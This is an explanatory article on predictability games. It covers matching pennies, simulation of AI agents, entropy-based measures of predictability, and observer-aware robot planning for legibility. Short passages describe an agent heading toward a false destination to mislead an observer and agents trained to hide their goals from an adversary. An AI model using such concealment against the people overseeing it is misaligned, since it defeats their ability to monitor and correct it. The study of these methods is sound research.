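# Predictability games: choosing a strategy when someone is predicting you

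## The agent, the observer and what each of them knows

In a predictability game, an agent acts while an observer tries to predict what it will do, and the prediction affects how well the agent does. A goalkeeper guessing which way a penalty will go is an observer, and so is a pedestrian judging whether an approaching car will stop. A correct prediction hurts the penalty taker but helps the driver. How the agent should behave depends on whether correct prediction helps or hurts it and on what the observer can find out, and the agent may be unsure of either.

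Two small games show the basic structure. In matching pennies, each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails, and then both reveal their coins. The observer's coin can be treated as a guess at the agent's. If the coins match, the observer gains one point and the agent loses one; if they differ, the agent gains one and the observer loses one. In the meeting game, two friends want to meet at one of two cafés but can't contact each other. The agent picks a café, and the observer goes to the one where it expects to find the agent. Each scores +1 if they meet and −1 if they miss each other. The moves are the same as in matching pennies, but the agent's scores have the opposite sign.

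In general, the agent has a *policy*, which is a rule, possibly random, for picking an action $a$ in each situation. (For a game played only once, the usual word is *strategy*.) The observer uses some access to the agent's past behaviour or inner workings to form a prediction $\hat a$. The agent then gets a payoff $U(a, \hat a)$. In matching pennies, $U$ is −1 when $\hat a = a$ and +1 otherwise. In the two small games, guessing and responding are the same act. In more realistic cases, the observer usually acts on the prediction, for example by diving left or stepping off the kerb, and the agent's payoff depends on that response. The observer also has a payoff, which may rise with the agent's, fall as the agent's rises, or be unrelated to it.

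Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, get that whole range from one payoff table. Their agent pulls one of two levers. The environment, in the observer's role, has put a reward behind one of them, and the agent scores 1 if it picks that lever and 0 otherwise. By default, the environment places the reward with probabilities $Q = (0.4, 0.6)$, but it can depart from these in response to the agent's strategy. It chooses lever $z$ with probability proportional to $Q(z)\,e^{\beta U(z)}$, where $U(z)$ is the agent's expected score if the reward is behind $z$. The environment is friendly when $\beta$ is positive, hostile when it is negative, and unaffected by the agent's strategy when it is zero.

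Suppose the agent flips a fair coin for every pull. Then $U(z)$ is one half for both levers, the environment has nothing to react to, and the agent wins half the time whatever $\beta$ is. If it instead pulls each lever 500 times by a fixed rule, the formula gives an average reward of 0.50 from the indifferent environment, about 0.72 from a friendly one ($\beta = 1$), 0.28 from a hostile one ($\beta = -1$) and 0.13 from a very hostile one ($\beta = -2$). The agent pulls each lever about equally often in both cases, which differ only in whether the environment could anticipate the next pull.

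### What the observer tries to predict

So far the observer has been guessing the agent's action. It might instead want to know the agent's policy, meaning the probability that the agent chooses each action, or the agent's goal. The observer can easily know one of these without knowing the others.

*How to Exhibit More Predictable Behaviors* (Lepers, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that crosses an empty room from one corner to the opposite one, watched by an observer who knows its destination. If the crossing takes $n$ steps in one direction and $m$ in the other, the robot has $\binom{n+m}{n}$ equally short routes to choose from, or 20 when $n$ and $m$ are both 3. In most of the room, the observer therefore cannot tell the robot's next step.

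An observer can also predict an agent's next move without knowing its goal. Miura and Zilberstein, in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, describe an agent that stacks lettered blocks to spell either ARMS or RAMS. The efficient plan for ARMS begins by taking the S block off its pile, and an efficient plan for RAMS includes the same move, so an observer could predict that move without knowing which word the agent will spell.

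Researchers who plan robot behaviour have separate words for the two properties. *Legibility* is how easily an observer can tell the agent's goal from its behaviour so far, and *predictability* is how easily an observer can tell what the agent will do next. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) expresses them as different probabilities. Given the behaviour so far, legibility is the probability the observer assigns to the agent's real goal, and predictability concerns the probability the observer assigns to the behaviour that follows. When the world itself is random, predicting the agent's next action also differs from predicting the next state. On a slippery floor, an observer may know that the robot will try to go left but not know where it will end up.

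An observer who knows the agent's policy can still predict its action wrongly if the policy is random, just as someone who knows that a coin lands heads 70% of the time can still bet wrongly on a flip.

### What the observer has to go on

The weakest access an observer can have is a record of the agent's past actions. In fictitious play, the observer counts how often the agent has taken each action and treats those frequencies as the probabilities for the next round. Brown described the method in 1951, and *Predicting Plans and Actions in Two-Player Repeated Games* (2020) gives it as an early example of modelling another agent. It works well against an agent that flips a biased coin, but badly against one that alternates between heads and tails, starting with heads. After each heads, the count favours heads, so the observer predicts heads and the agent plays tails. After each tails, the counts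 are level and the observer has to guess. In the long run, the observer is right only a quarter of the time.

So what an observer can learn from a record of behaviour depends on its hypotheses about what might have produced it. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (2024) shows how better hypotheses can help an observer who sees an opponent's past moves but does not know the payoffs of the game. The observer starts from a list of every possible payoff table combined with every deterministic strategy in some family, and predicts from that list. If the opponent always follows one of those strategies, the observer makes at most on the order of $n^2 + \log|\mathbb{S}|$ mistakes in total, where $n$ is the size of the payoff table and $|\mathbb{S}|$ is the number of strategies in the family. The guarantee does not cover an opponent who randomises.

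An observer may instead know the policy outright because the agent has announced it or someone else has published it. An observer has the strongest access when it can run a copy of the agent and watch what the copy does, which is known in the literature as *simulation*. This applies more naturally to software than to people, and *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) builds its theory around an AI system whose source code the other party can obtain. In the paper's model, the observer gives up some payoff to simulate the agent and learns the action the agent will take.

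Whether a copy reveals that much depends on where the randomness comes from. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. Bob sends a robot to play for him, and Alice may analyse it first. If the robot carries its own random number generator and Alice cannot predict the generator, she learns only that the robot plays each move a third of the time, which doesn't help her. If she can predict it, she wins every round. Bob could instead roll a die at home and send one of three robots that each play a single move. Alice would face the same odds before analysing the robot, but any analysis would reveal its move. Randomising protects Bob if the move is drawn after Alice's analysis or is hidden from it.

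### Matching pennies against each kind of observer

A *mixed strategy* assigns probabilities to actions and then draws one, while a *pure strategy* always picks the same action. In matching pennies, the agent plays heads with probability $q$.

A *best response* is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against a given strategy of the other party. If $q$ is 0.7, the observer's best response is to guess heads every time, which wins 70% of the rounds, loses 30% and so takes an average of 0.4 points a round from the agent. More generally, an observer who knows $q$ and plays a best response takes an average of $|2q-1|$ points a round. At $q = \tfrac12$ that is zero, so an observer who knows the agent's policy exactly does no better than one who guesses at random.

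An observer who foresees the draw takes a full point every round, whatever $q$ is. The table gives the agent's average payoff per round.

| Agent plays heads | Observer flips a coin | Observer knows the policy | Observer foresees the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 70% of the time | 0 | −0.4 | −1 |
| always | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The difference between the last two columns is how much more the observer earns by foreseeing the action than by knowing only the policy. Kovařík and colleagues, in the 2023 paper, call this the *value of information* of simulation. They define it as what the simulator would earn by responding to each action separately, minus what it earns from a single best response to the whole mixture. In matching pennies, where the agent plays heads with probability $q$, this is $1 - |2q-1|$, which is 0 if the agent always plays heads and 1 if it mixes evenly.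 Against even mixing, an observer who knows only the odds can expect to earn nothing, so it has the most to gain from seeing the draw. The same paper proves that in zero-sum games such as this one, where one side's gain is the other's loss, simulation benefits only the simulator.

In the meeting game, every sign in the table flips, so the advice is reversed too. An agent whose policy the observer knows should always go to the same café, and it hardly matters which. Foreseeing the draw helps both friends, but it isn't needed if the agent has a fixed habit.

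A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, one for each party, such that neither party could do better by changing its strategy alone. Matching pennies has exactly one, in which both sides play fifty-fifty. If the agent leaned towards heads, the observer would always guess heads, the agent would then do better by always playing tails, the observer would switch to tails, and so on. At least one side has a reason to change unless both mix evenly. The meeting game has three equilibria: both friends go to the first café, both go to the second, or each flips a coin. The third is worse for both friends because they miss each other half the time, but it is still an equilibrium because a friend who flips a fair coin gives the other no reason to prefer either café. An agent that wants others to predict it therefore can't determine which equilibrium to expect from the equilibrium concept alone.

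It also assumes that neither party responds to the other's actual choice of strategy. That assumption fails when the agent makes a *commitment*, fixing its strategy before the observer responds to it. It also fails, more strangely, in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory in which the predictor acts on its forecast before the agent chooses.

### Behaviour that unfolds over time

Most agents act more than once, and what they do now changes what they can do later. The standard model for this is the *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities $T(s,a,s')$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Each transition also has a reward. A policy assigns to every state a probability distribution over actions, and its value is its expected total reward, often with later rewards counting slightly less. "Markov" means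 that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

In the mazes of Lepers and colleagues, for example, the state is the cell the robot occupies, and the actions are up, down, left and right. From an ordinary cell, the robot moves one cell unless a wall blocks it. From a slippery cell, it slides two cells instead of one with probability one half, if there is room. Each move gives a reward of −0.04, hitting a wall gives −1, and reaching the goal gives +1. A detour of two extra moves therefore lowers the total reward by 0.08, so an agent that maximizes only this reward will never take one.

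In that model, the reward doesn't depend on who is watching. Miura and Zilberstein add the observer by letting the reward depend on the observer's belief, so a detour can be worth taking for what it conveys. For example, a self-driving car approaching a crosswalk saves time by braking late, but the pedestrian may feel unsafe, so a car that plans for this will slow down further away. The reward uses the belief that the agent *assumes* the observer will form from the history of states and actions. Most of the theory depends on this *observer model*, the agent's picture of what the observer sees, believes and wants, and that picture can be wrong.

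A common assumption is that the observer thinks the agent is unaware of being watched. This is often reasonable for a passer-by watching a robot, but much less so when the agent means to deceive. Miura and Zilberstein imagine an agent with two possible destinations, X and Y, that heads for Y to mislead. An observer who suspects the trick will conclude that the real destination is X. Their framework can represent a suspicious observer if the modeller includes the suspicion in the assumed belief, but the modeller has to decide how many rounds of "it thinks that I think" to include.

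*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) drops another assumption, that the observer sees everything. The observer gets only partial signals, and the agent may choose a path because it runs through the observer's field of view. The agent still knows exactly which signals the observer has received. That seems fair for a fixed camera, but it is a strong assumption for a person who may have been looking at a phone.

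### A subject without a settled name

"Predictability game" is not an established term. Lepers and colleagues come about as close as anyone with "predictability problems", their term for planning that optimises the predictions an outside observer could make. The relevant work is spread across observer-aware planning in robotics; commitment games in economics and computer science, where a leader fixes a strategy and a follower responds; security games, where a defender randomises patrols against an attacker who may be watching; and the part of decision theory that developed around Newcomb's problem. These literatures rarely cite one another. For instance, none of the 34 works that Ortega and Legg cite is on observer-aware planning or Newcomb's problem. The simulation papers are among the exceptions. Kovařík and colleagues explicitly relate their 2023 model to commitment and to games between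 programs that can read each other's source code.

Even within robot planning, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) found in their survey *Explicability?* that the terms for behaviour an observer can interpret had overlapping and sometimes conflicting meanings. They also pointed out that work on "privacy" and "security" in planning addresses the same problem for an agent that wants to hide. An example is *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2018), in which an agent must reach a target and avoid unsafe states while keeping its path hard to guess.

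The word "predictable" has had more than one meaning. In an early proposal, which Miura and Zilberstein trace to Dragan and colleagues in 2013, a path is more predictable the more efficient it is, because a sensible observer would expect an efficient path. Fisac and colleagues later proposed measuring predictability as the probability that an observer who has seen the first few actions assigns to the rest. The two definitions give different results in the empty room, where all 20 short routes are equally efficient but an observer at the starting corner has no better than a one in twenty chance of naming the right one.

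## How predictability is measured

Researchers measure predictability in several ways because observers need different information for different tasks. An observer who bets once on the agent's next action needs to know only which action is most likely. One who can keep guessing also needs to know how the other actions rank by likelihood, and one who has to record a whole path needs the probabilities at every step. Which of two agents is easier to predict can therefore depend on the measure.

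### Predicting a single action

Suppose the observer knows the probability $p(a)$ of each action $a$. The *surprise* of an action is $\log_2 \frac{1}{p(a)}$ bits. It is 0 for an action that was certain, 1 for an action with probability one half and 3 for an action with probability one eighth. *Shannon entropy* is the average surprise:

$$H(p) = \sum_a p(a)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(a)}$$

In matching pennies, an agent that plays heads or tails with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit, one that plays heads 70% of the time has 0.88 bits, and one that always plays heads has 0 bits.

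An observer with a single bet should place it on the most likely action. The chance that this guess is right is the *guessing probability*, $\max_a p(a)$, which is 0.5, 0.7 and 1 for the same three agents. *Min-entropy* expresses this chance in bits as $-\log_2 \max_a p(a)$. As *On the Key-Uncertainty of Quantum Ciphers* points out, min-entropy matters more to someone who gets only one draw, whereas Shannon entropy describes the average over many.

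With only two actions, entropy and guessing probability always agree on which agent is easier to predict. With more actions, they may not. Compare a coin-flipper, which takes each of two actions with probability 0.5, with a nine-way agent, which takes a favourite action with probability 0.6 and each of eight others with probability 0.05. The coin-flipper's entropy is 1 bit. The nine-way agent's entropy is

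$$0.6\log_2\frac{1}{0.6} + 8\times 0.05\log_2\frac{1}{0.05} \approx 0.44 + 1.73 = 2.17 \text{ bits}$$

An agent that takes one action 60% of the time and spreads the other 40% evenly over eight rare actions has higher entropy than an agent that flips a fair coin between two actions. But an observer with one guess is right 60% of the time against the first agent and 50% of the time against the second. Most of the first agent's entropy comes from its rare actions, which don't change the observer's best guess. If the agent spread the same 40% over eighty actions, its entropy would rise further and the observer would still be right 60% of the time.

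Giving the observer a second guess changes which agent is easier to predict. Two guesses always catch the coin-flipper but catch the nine-way agent only 65% of the time. *Evaluating Multiple Guesses by an Adversary via a Tunable Loss Function* (2021) studies observers who have a fixed number of guesses. A hacker faces this limit when a website locks the account after a few wrong passwords.

If the observer has unlimited guesses, a natural measure is the average number they need. The observer does best by guessing in decreasing order of probability. If the actions are numbered in that order, the average is $\sum_i i\,p(a_i)$, which is 1.5 for the coin-flipper and $0.6 + 0.05 \times (2 + 3 + \dots + 9) = 2.8$ for the nine-way agent.

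Massey (1994), in *Guessing and Entropy*, proved that the average number of guesses an observer needs to find the agent's action is at least $\tfrac14 2^{H} + 1$ when the entropy $H$ is 2 bits or more. High entropy therefore guarantees a high average, but the average can also be high when entropy is low. For example, if an agent takes its usual action 99% of the time and otherwise picks at random from a million equally likely alternatives, its entropy is only 0.28 bits, but the observer needs about 5,000 guesses on average. Almost all of those guesses come from the 1% of cases in which the agent does something unusual.

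The observer can do much better if it may ask about groups of actions instead of one at a time, a distinction made in *Guesswork with Quantum Side Information* (2020). Against the nine-way agent, it should first ask whether the agent took its favourite action. If the answer is no, eight actions remain, and three more questions are enough because each can halve the possibilities. The average is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 4 = 2.2$ questions, just above the entropy of 2.17 bits. Each answer can be recorded as one binary digit, so 2.2 is also the average length of the shortest code for a single action. Entropy is therefore a suitable measure when the observer has to record what the agent did.

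| Observer | Measure | Coin-flipper | Nine-way agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets once | Guessing probability | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Has two guesses | Chance that one is right | 1 | 0.65 |
| Guesses until it is right | Average number of guesses | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Records the action | Entropy | 1 bit | 2.17 bits |

Ghosh and Nandakumar (2012), in *Predictive Complexity and Generalized Entropy Rate of Stationary Ergodic Processes*, use a general definition that shows how such measures are related. It starts from a *loss function*, which assigns a penalty to each prediction for each outcome. The *generalised entropy* is the smallest average loss that any predictor can achieve. If the observer states probabilities and its loss is the surprise of the outcome (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome), the generalised entropy is Shannon entropy. If the observer names one action and its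 loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the generalised entropy is 1 minus the guessing probability. To measure how predictable it is, an agent therefore has to know how much the observer loses from a wrong prediction.

### Predicting a sequence of actions

If an agent alternates between heads and tails, its action frequencies have an entropy of 1 bit, just like a fair coin's, but an observer who has noticed the pattern is never wrong. *Conditional entropy* separates the two cases. It is the average surprise of the next action, $X_2$, for an observer who has seen the previous one, $X_1$:

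$$H(X_2 \mid X_1) = \sum_{x_1, x_2} p(x_1, x_2)\,\log_2\frac{1}{p(x_2 \mid x_1)}$$

The entropy rate is 0 bits per action for an agent that alternates between heads and tails, 1 bit for one that flips a fair coin, and 0.47 bits for one that repeats its last action 90% of the time. All three play heads half the time in the long run.

The entropy of a whole sequence is the entropy of the first action plus the conditional entropy of each later action given everything before it. Over 100 actions, the fair coin has 100 bits of entropy and the agent that tends to repeat itself has about 47. The alternating agent has 1 bit if the observer doesn't know which side it starts on, and 0 otherwise. The *entropy rate* is the limit of the sequence's entropy divided by the number of actions, as that number grows. It is 1, 0.47 and 0 bits per action for these agents. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics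 Through Entropy Rate Minimization* uses this rate to measure the predictability of agents that learn by trial and error.

The entropy rate suits behaviour that goes on indefinitely. If a robot reaches its destination and stops, its entropy rate is zero however erratic the route was, because the total entropy stays fixed while the number of time steps grows. *Unpredictable Planning Under Partial Observability* (Hibbard, Savas and colleagues, 2019) uses the total entropy of the path for an agent that has a task to finish while an observer tries to infer its future positions from its past ones.

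Another measure of predictability is the expected number of wrong predictions along a path. Before each step, the observer predicts the action it thinks is most likely, and the measure adds up the probabilities that these predictions are wrong. Lepers and colleagues base the reward in their planning method on this measure.

Total entropy and the error count can rank two robots differently, even in the empty room. A robot that needs three steps up and three to the right has 20 shortest routes. A route-picker chooses among all 20 with equal probability. A step-flipper tosses a fair coin at each step while it still needs to move in both directions, then goes straight once only one direction remains. The observer knows how each robot chooses.

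| | Route-picker | Step-flipper |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the route | 4.32 bits | 4.13 bits |
| Chance of naming the whole route in advance | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Expected wrong predictions over six steps | 1.90 | 2.06 |

The route-picker has more entropy, and its route is harder to name in advance, but an observer who bets step by step makes fewer mistakes against it. To make all the routes equally likely, the route-picker must favour the direction in which it has further to go. After two steps up, for example, it still needs one step up and three to the right. Three of the four remaining routes begin with a step to the right, so an observer who bets on right wins 75% of the time. Against the step-flipper, the same bet wins half the time. A robot avoiding someone waiting on its route should therefore randomise differently from one dodging someone standing next to it.

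### Inferring a hidden goal

The measures above concern what the agent does. To measure how much its behaviour gives away about its goal, researchers use *mutual information*. If $G$ is the goal and $X$ is what the observer sees, it is

$$I(G;X) = H(G) - H(G \mid X)$$

or the average number of bits by which seeing $X$ reduces the observer's uncertainty about $G$.

Suppose a robot is equally likely to be heading for destination X or Y, and the observer sees its first step. If the robot goes left 90% of the time when heading for X and 10% of the time when heading for Y, the step conveys $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits about the destination. If it goes left 70% of the time in both cases, the step conveys nothing about the destination, although the observer can't be sure beforehand which step it will take. If it always goes left for X and right for Y, an observer who doesn't know the destination has an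 even chance of predicting the step, but learns the destination by seeing it.

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, train an agent, Alice, whose goal a second agent, Bob, has to infer. They add a multiple of the mutual information between Alice's goal and her behavior to her reward, positive if Bob is a friend and negative if he is an enemy. One version uses the information in her actions, given the state she is in. Another uses the states alone, which is more realistic if Bob can see a robot arm's position but not the forces on its joints. Zero information means that Bob can't guess the goal better than chance from the actions or states being measured. A positive amount is only an upper limit on what he can learn, because he may lack the computing power to work out the goal.

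Strouse and colleagues also argue that when there are only two goals, maximising information amounts to minimising Bob's errors, because the entropy of his belief and his chance of a wrong guess rise together. That is true of any one belief, but it can fail when one averages over the different things Bob might see. For the robot whose first step conveys 0.53 bits, an observer who guesses the goal from that step is wrong 10% of the time. A different robot might go the right way for its goal 70% of the time and otherwise stand still. Its behaviour conveys more information, 0.7 bits, but the observer is wrong more often, 15% of the time, because they have to guess blindly whenever it stands still.

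### When the observer's model is wrong or limited

So far, the observer has known the agent's true probabilities $p$. If it believes in different probabilities $q$, its average surprise is the *cross-entropy*:

$$H(p,q) = \sum_a p(a)\log_2\frac{1}{q(a)} = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The extra term is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of $p$ from $q$, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\log_2\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$. It is zero if the observer's model is right and positive otherwise.

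Suppose a robot always turns left at a junction, but the observer believes it turns left only 10% of the time. The robot's entropy is zero, but the observer's surprise is $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits at every turn, all of it due to the bad model. If the robot tossed a fair coin and the observer knew that, the average surprise would be only 1 bit. The observer would also win half its bets against the coin, whereas here it bets on right and always loses. So for an agent that wants others to predict it, choosing the same action every time isn't enough if they expect a different one.

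A bad model does not always harm an observer who only has to bet. If the robot turns left 60% of the time and the observer estimates 99%, the average surprise is 2.67 bits, compared with 0.97 bits under a correct model. But the observer still bets on left, as it would with a correct model. Its chance of winning the bet is the true probability of the action it *believes* is most likely. Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone propose a security measure based on min-entropy for attackers whose beliefs may be inaccurate or out of date.

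An observer with unlimited guesses sometimes doesn't need a model. The average number of guesses needed to find a secret string grows with the string's length, and *Guesswork Subject to a Total Entropy Budget* (2017) notes that the growth rate is the same whether or not the attacker knows the probabilities.

The observer may also be unable to use the information it has. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. In Shannon's theory, these carry a great deal of information about the sender's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decipher them. For an observer who can't, they carry almost none that is usable. Xu and colleagues therefore define entropy relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of models that the observer is able to use:

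$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{f[x](y)}\right]$$

Here $f[x](y)$ is the probability that model $f$ gives to outcome $y$ after seeing $x$. The formula gives the lowest average surprise that any model in the set can achieve. Adding models can lower this value but never raise it. If the set contains every possible model, this value equals ordinary conditional entropy.

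The agent that alternates between heads and tails illustrates the definition. An observer that can only assign fixed odds to heads averages at least 1 bit of surprise per action, but one that can also use the previous action can reach zero. People differ in a similar way when they predict text. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* cites measurements by Cover and King, who had people predict English one character at a time. Results for individual subjects ranged from 1.3 to 1.7 bits per character.

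In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, an essay on physics and free will, Aaronson (2013) also observes that a system may be unpredictable to one observer and perfectly predictable to another. He wants to know whether physics itself limits the prediction of human brains, so he calls a system predictable if some physically possible technology could give accurate probabilities for what it will do, without destroying it. Even a fair coin-flipper can be predictable in this sense, since an observer may know its odds exactly.

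Aaronson's standard is useful to an agent that has to prepare for the most capable observer possible, but less useful to a driver approaching a crosswalk, who needs to know what a particular pedestrian expects.

### Measurements in a game and in the logs of AI agents

*InfoChess* (Murphy, 2026) introduces a chess variant in which the players compete only at prediction. There are no captures. On each turn, a player moves a piece, then moves the king, and then assigns each square a probability that the opponent's king is there. The player's score for the turn is the probability assigned to the king's actual square. Pieces matter because they reveal parts of the board or block the opponent's view.

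Murphy records the entropy of each player's belief about the king's position. This measures how unsure the player is, but not whether its belief is accurate, so Murphy also computes the cross-entropy between the king's true distribution and the belief. The two figures were mostly close, but they diverged in games against an agent that had learned to play by trial and error. The model that supplied the beliefs had learned from games between simpler players, whose kings moved at random, so it had little chance to learn how this opponent would move.

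Some of Murphy's programmed players moved their king to whichever square the opponent was least likely to see. Hiding the king this way lowered the score of the weakest opponent that looked for it systematically, and raised the entropy of that opponent's belief. But the learning agent had more trouble with players that moved their king at random than with otherwise identical players that hid it. Murphy tentatively suggests that hiding made the king's moves less random, which the learning agent could exploit.

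InfoChess scores are closer to guessing probability than to entropy. Suppose a player thinks the king is on one square with probability 0.6 and on another with probability 0.4. A player who reports exactly that can expect $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$ points, but one who puts all the probability on the more likely square can expect 0.6. Murphy chose this scoring rule partly to spare human players from filling in probabilities for the whole board. A score based on the logarithm of the probability would have made honest reporting the best strategy.

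Developers have also begun to compute entropy from the logs of AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task by calling tools such as a search engine. In *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, Arigbabu (2026) calculates *action entropy* from how often each type of action occurs and *trajectory entropy* from how often each complete sequence of actions occurs. In one test, an agent that drew up study plans took the same five steps in the same order on every run. Its action entropy was $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits, the highest possible with five types of action, but its trajectory entropy was zero, so anyone who had seen one run could have predicted every step of the next.

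That test had only six runs, and the fixed sequence came from the way Arigbabu standardised the logs, so it is weak evidence of how predictable such agents are in general. The two measures also diverged in his 72 artificial runs, where the agent design with the highest action entropy, 2.80 bits, did not have the highest trajectory entropy. Arigbabu recommends using the figures to detect changes in an agent's behaviour, not as quality scores.

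The results also depend on which actions count as the same. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) calculates action entropy over distinct messages, so an agent that never repeats a message word for word has the highest entropy possible for the length of its log, even if it does the same kind of thing throughout. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates the sequence of tools an agent calls from the details it passes to them, on the hypothesis that the sequence varies much less between runs than the details do.

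*GraphACM* (2026) comes closer to measuring conditional entropy. It repeats a task several times, groups equivalent states across runs and compares the actions the agent took within each group. It therefore counts two runs as inconsistent only where the agent acted differently in the same situation.

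## Choosing to be easy to predict

An agent that wants others to predict it has to decide what they need to know. Someone handing a robot its next tool needs to know the robot's goal, while someone crossing its path needs to know its next few steps. Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish making an agent's goal or next steps predictable from *explicability*, which is how closely the agent's plan matches what an observer who knows its goal would expect.

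Suppose a robot stands against the middle of the bottom wall of an empty room. Charging station X is three cells to the right and three up, and station Y is three cells to the left and three up. The observer expects a shortest route but doesn't know which station the robot wants. If the robot first steps to the right, the observer can rule out Y and infer that the goal is X. The observer still can't tell which route the robot will take, because ten of the shortest routes to X begin with that step. All ten are explicable, since each is as short as the observer expects.

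To give away its route as well, the robot should keep going right. The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) scores a partly completed plan higher when the observer thinks there are fewer ways the robot could finish it, and the planner picks the next action that leaves the fewest. In the room, three steps to the right cut the number of shortest routes to X from 20 to 10, then 4, then 1. Going up instead of right on the second step would have left 6.

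A plan can also be predictable without being explicable. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a robot that avoids the direct route because its protruding arm might hit a wall. An observer who doesn't know about the arm will find the detour odd, but once the robot has set off, they can predict the rest of its route.

### Making the end of a plan obvious from its start

In a household kitchen, a person may already know that the robot is going to chop the vegetables and want to know in what order. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, study cases like this, where the observer knows the goal and sees the first $t$ actions. They define the *t-predictability* of a plan as the probability that the observer correctly infers all the remaining actions:

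$$\mathcal{P}_t = P(a_{t+1},\dots,a_T \mid S, G, a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

Here $S$ is the starting state, $G$ the goal and $T$ the number of actions in the plan. A legible robot has a fixed goal to convey, but a t-predictable robot can choose both the start and the end of its plan, so that people can infer the end from the start. In one example, a robot has to visit five targets in any order. The shortest path begins at target 5 and makes target 4 the obvious next stop, but leaves the order of the other three unclear. If the robot begins at target 1 instead, people can be fairly sure it will continue with 2, 3, 4 and 5.

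Fisac and colleagues calculate the probability by assuming that the observer expects efficient plans more than inefficient ones. The observer gives each plan a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta c}$, where $c$ is the quantity an efficient plan keeps low, such as its length, and $\beta$ is how rational the observer takes the robot to be. When $\beta$ is very large, the observer is certain that the robot will take the most efficient plan, and when it is close to zero, the observer considers every plan about equally likely.

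Suppose the robot can start in two ways. After the first start, it can finish by a path of length 10 or 11, and after the second, by a path of length 12 or 16. With $\beta = 1$, the observer expects the shorter finish with probability $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$ in the first case and $1/(1+e^{-4}) \approx 0.98$ in the second. The second probability is higher because the alternative finish is much worse, so a t-predictable planner chooses the second start even though its finish is longer. By the same reasoning, a robot that can go through either of two passages should choose the narrower one, which leaves it less room to vary its path.

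The cost of the first $t$ actions cancels out of this calculation because every finish the observer compares has the same start. The planner will therefore accept a very inefficient start if it makes the remaining actions clear.

Fisac and colleagues tested this online with 200 participants, who watched a robot visit zero, one or two targets and then predicted the order of the rest. Each participant saw three robots, which planned for observers who had seen zero, one and two targets respectively. The model's probabilities correlated closely with people's success rates (0.87). People generally predicted best when the robot had planned for the number of targets they had seen. But when they had seen two, the robot that planned for two had no statistically significant advantage over the one that planned for one. The researchers picked layouts where they expected large gains, so the benefit may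 be smaller in an ordinary task.

Many people disliked the odd starts. People who saw two targets didn't prefer the robot that had planned for them to see two over the robot that had planned for them to see one. One person who saw fewer than two wrote, "I want to beat this robot against a wall." A robot that doesn't know when people will start trying to predict it may therefore do better with a compromise. Fisac and colleagues suggest maximising a weighted combination of $t$-predictability for several values of $t$.

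In a smaller, in-person test, fourteen people steered a toy robot to jam the sensors at a larger robot's third, fourth and fifth stops before it arrived. They succeeded more often when the larger robot planned to be predictable after its first stop than when it took the shortest path, and 12 of the 14 preferred working with the predictable robot.

### Putting the observer's belief into the reward

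Fisac and colleagues assume that the outcome of each action is certain and that the observer knows the goal. Miura and Zilberstein drop both assumptions in their *observer-aware Markov decision process*. This model keeps the states, actions and transition probabilities of an ordinary Markov decision process and adds a set of *types*, such as the goals the agent might have. The observer starts with a belief about the agent's type and updates it as the agent acts.

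The planner first solves an ordinary decision problem for each type $\theta$. This gives $Q^*(s,a\mid\theta)$, the total reward that an agent of that type can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. The planner then assumes that the observer expects better actions more often, according to a *softmax* rule:

$$\hat\pi(a \mid s,\theta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a\mid\theta)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a'\mid\theta)}}$$

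When the agent acts, the observer updates their belief $b$ by Bayes' rule. If the transition probabilities are the same for every type, the new belief is

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{\hat\pi(a \mid s,\theta)\,b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \hat\pi(a \mid s,\theta')\,b(\theta')}$$

For legibility, the agent's reward can be minus the distance between this belief and complete certainty about the agent's true goal.

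In one of Miura and Zilberstein's mazes, the agent may be heading for A or B. Their observer gives a first step south a probability of about 0.08 if the goal is A and 0.05 if it is B. The step is unlikely under either goal, but an observer who began with even odds and saw it would give A a probability of $0.08/(0.08+0.05) \approx 0.62$. An agent that wants to reveal that its goal is A will therefore detour south. In the block-stacking task, the most legible plan for ARMS puts off moving the S block and first stacks R on A, which makes RAMS harder to spell with the blocks.

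A detour can also make the agent look aimless. Miura and Zilberstein model explicability by adding a type that moves at random and penalising the agent when the observer considers that type likely. Heading away from both goals makes the random type seem more likely, so an agent that optimises for both legibility and explicability takes a smaller detour.

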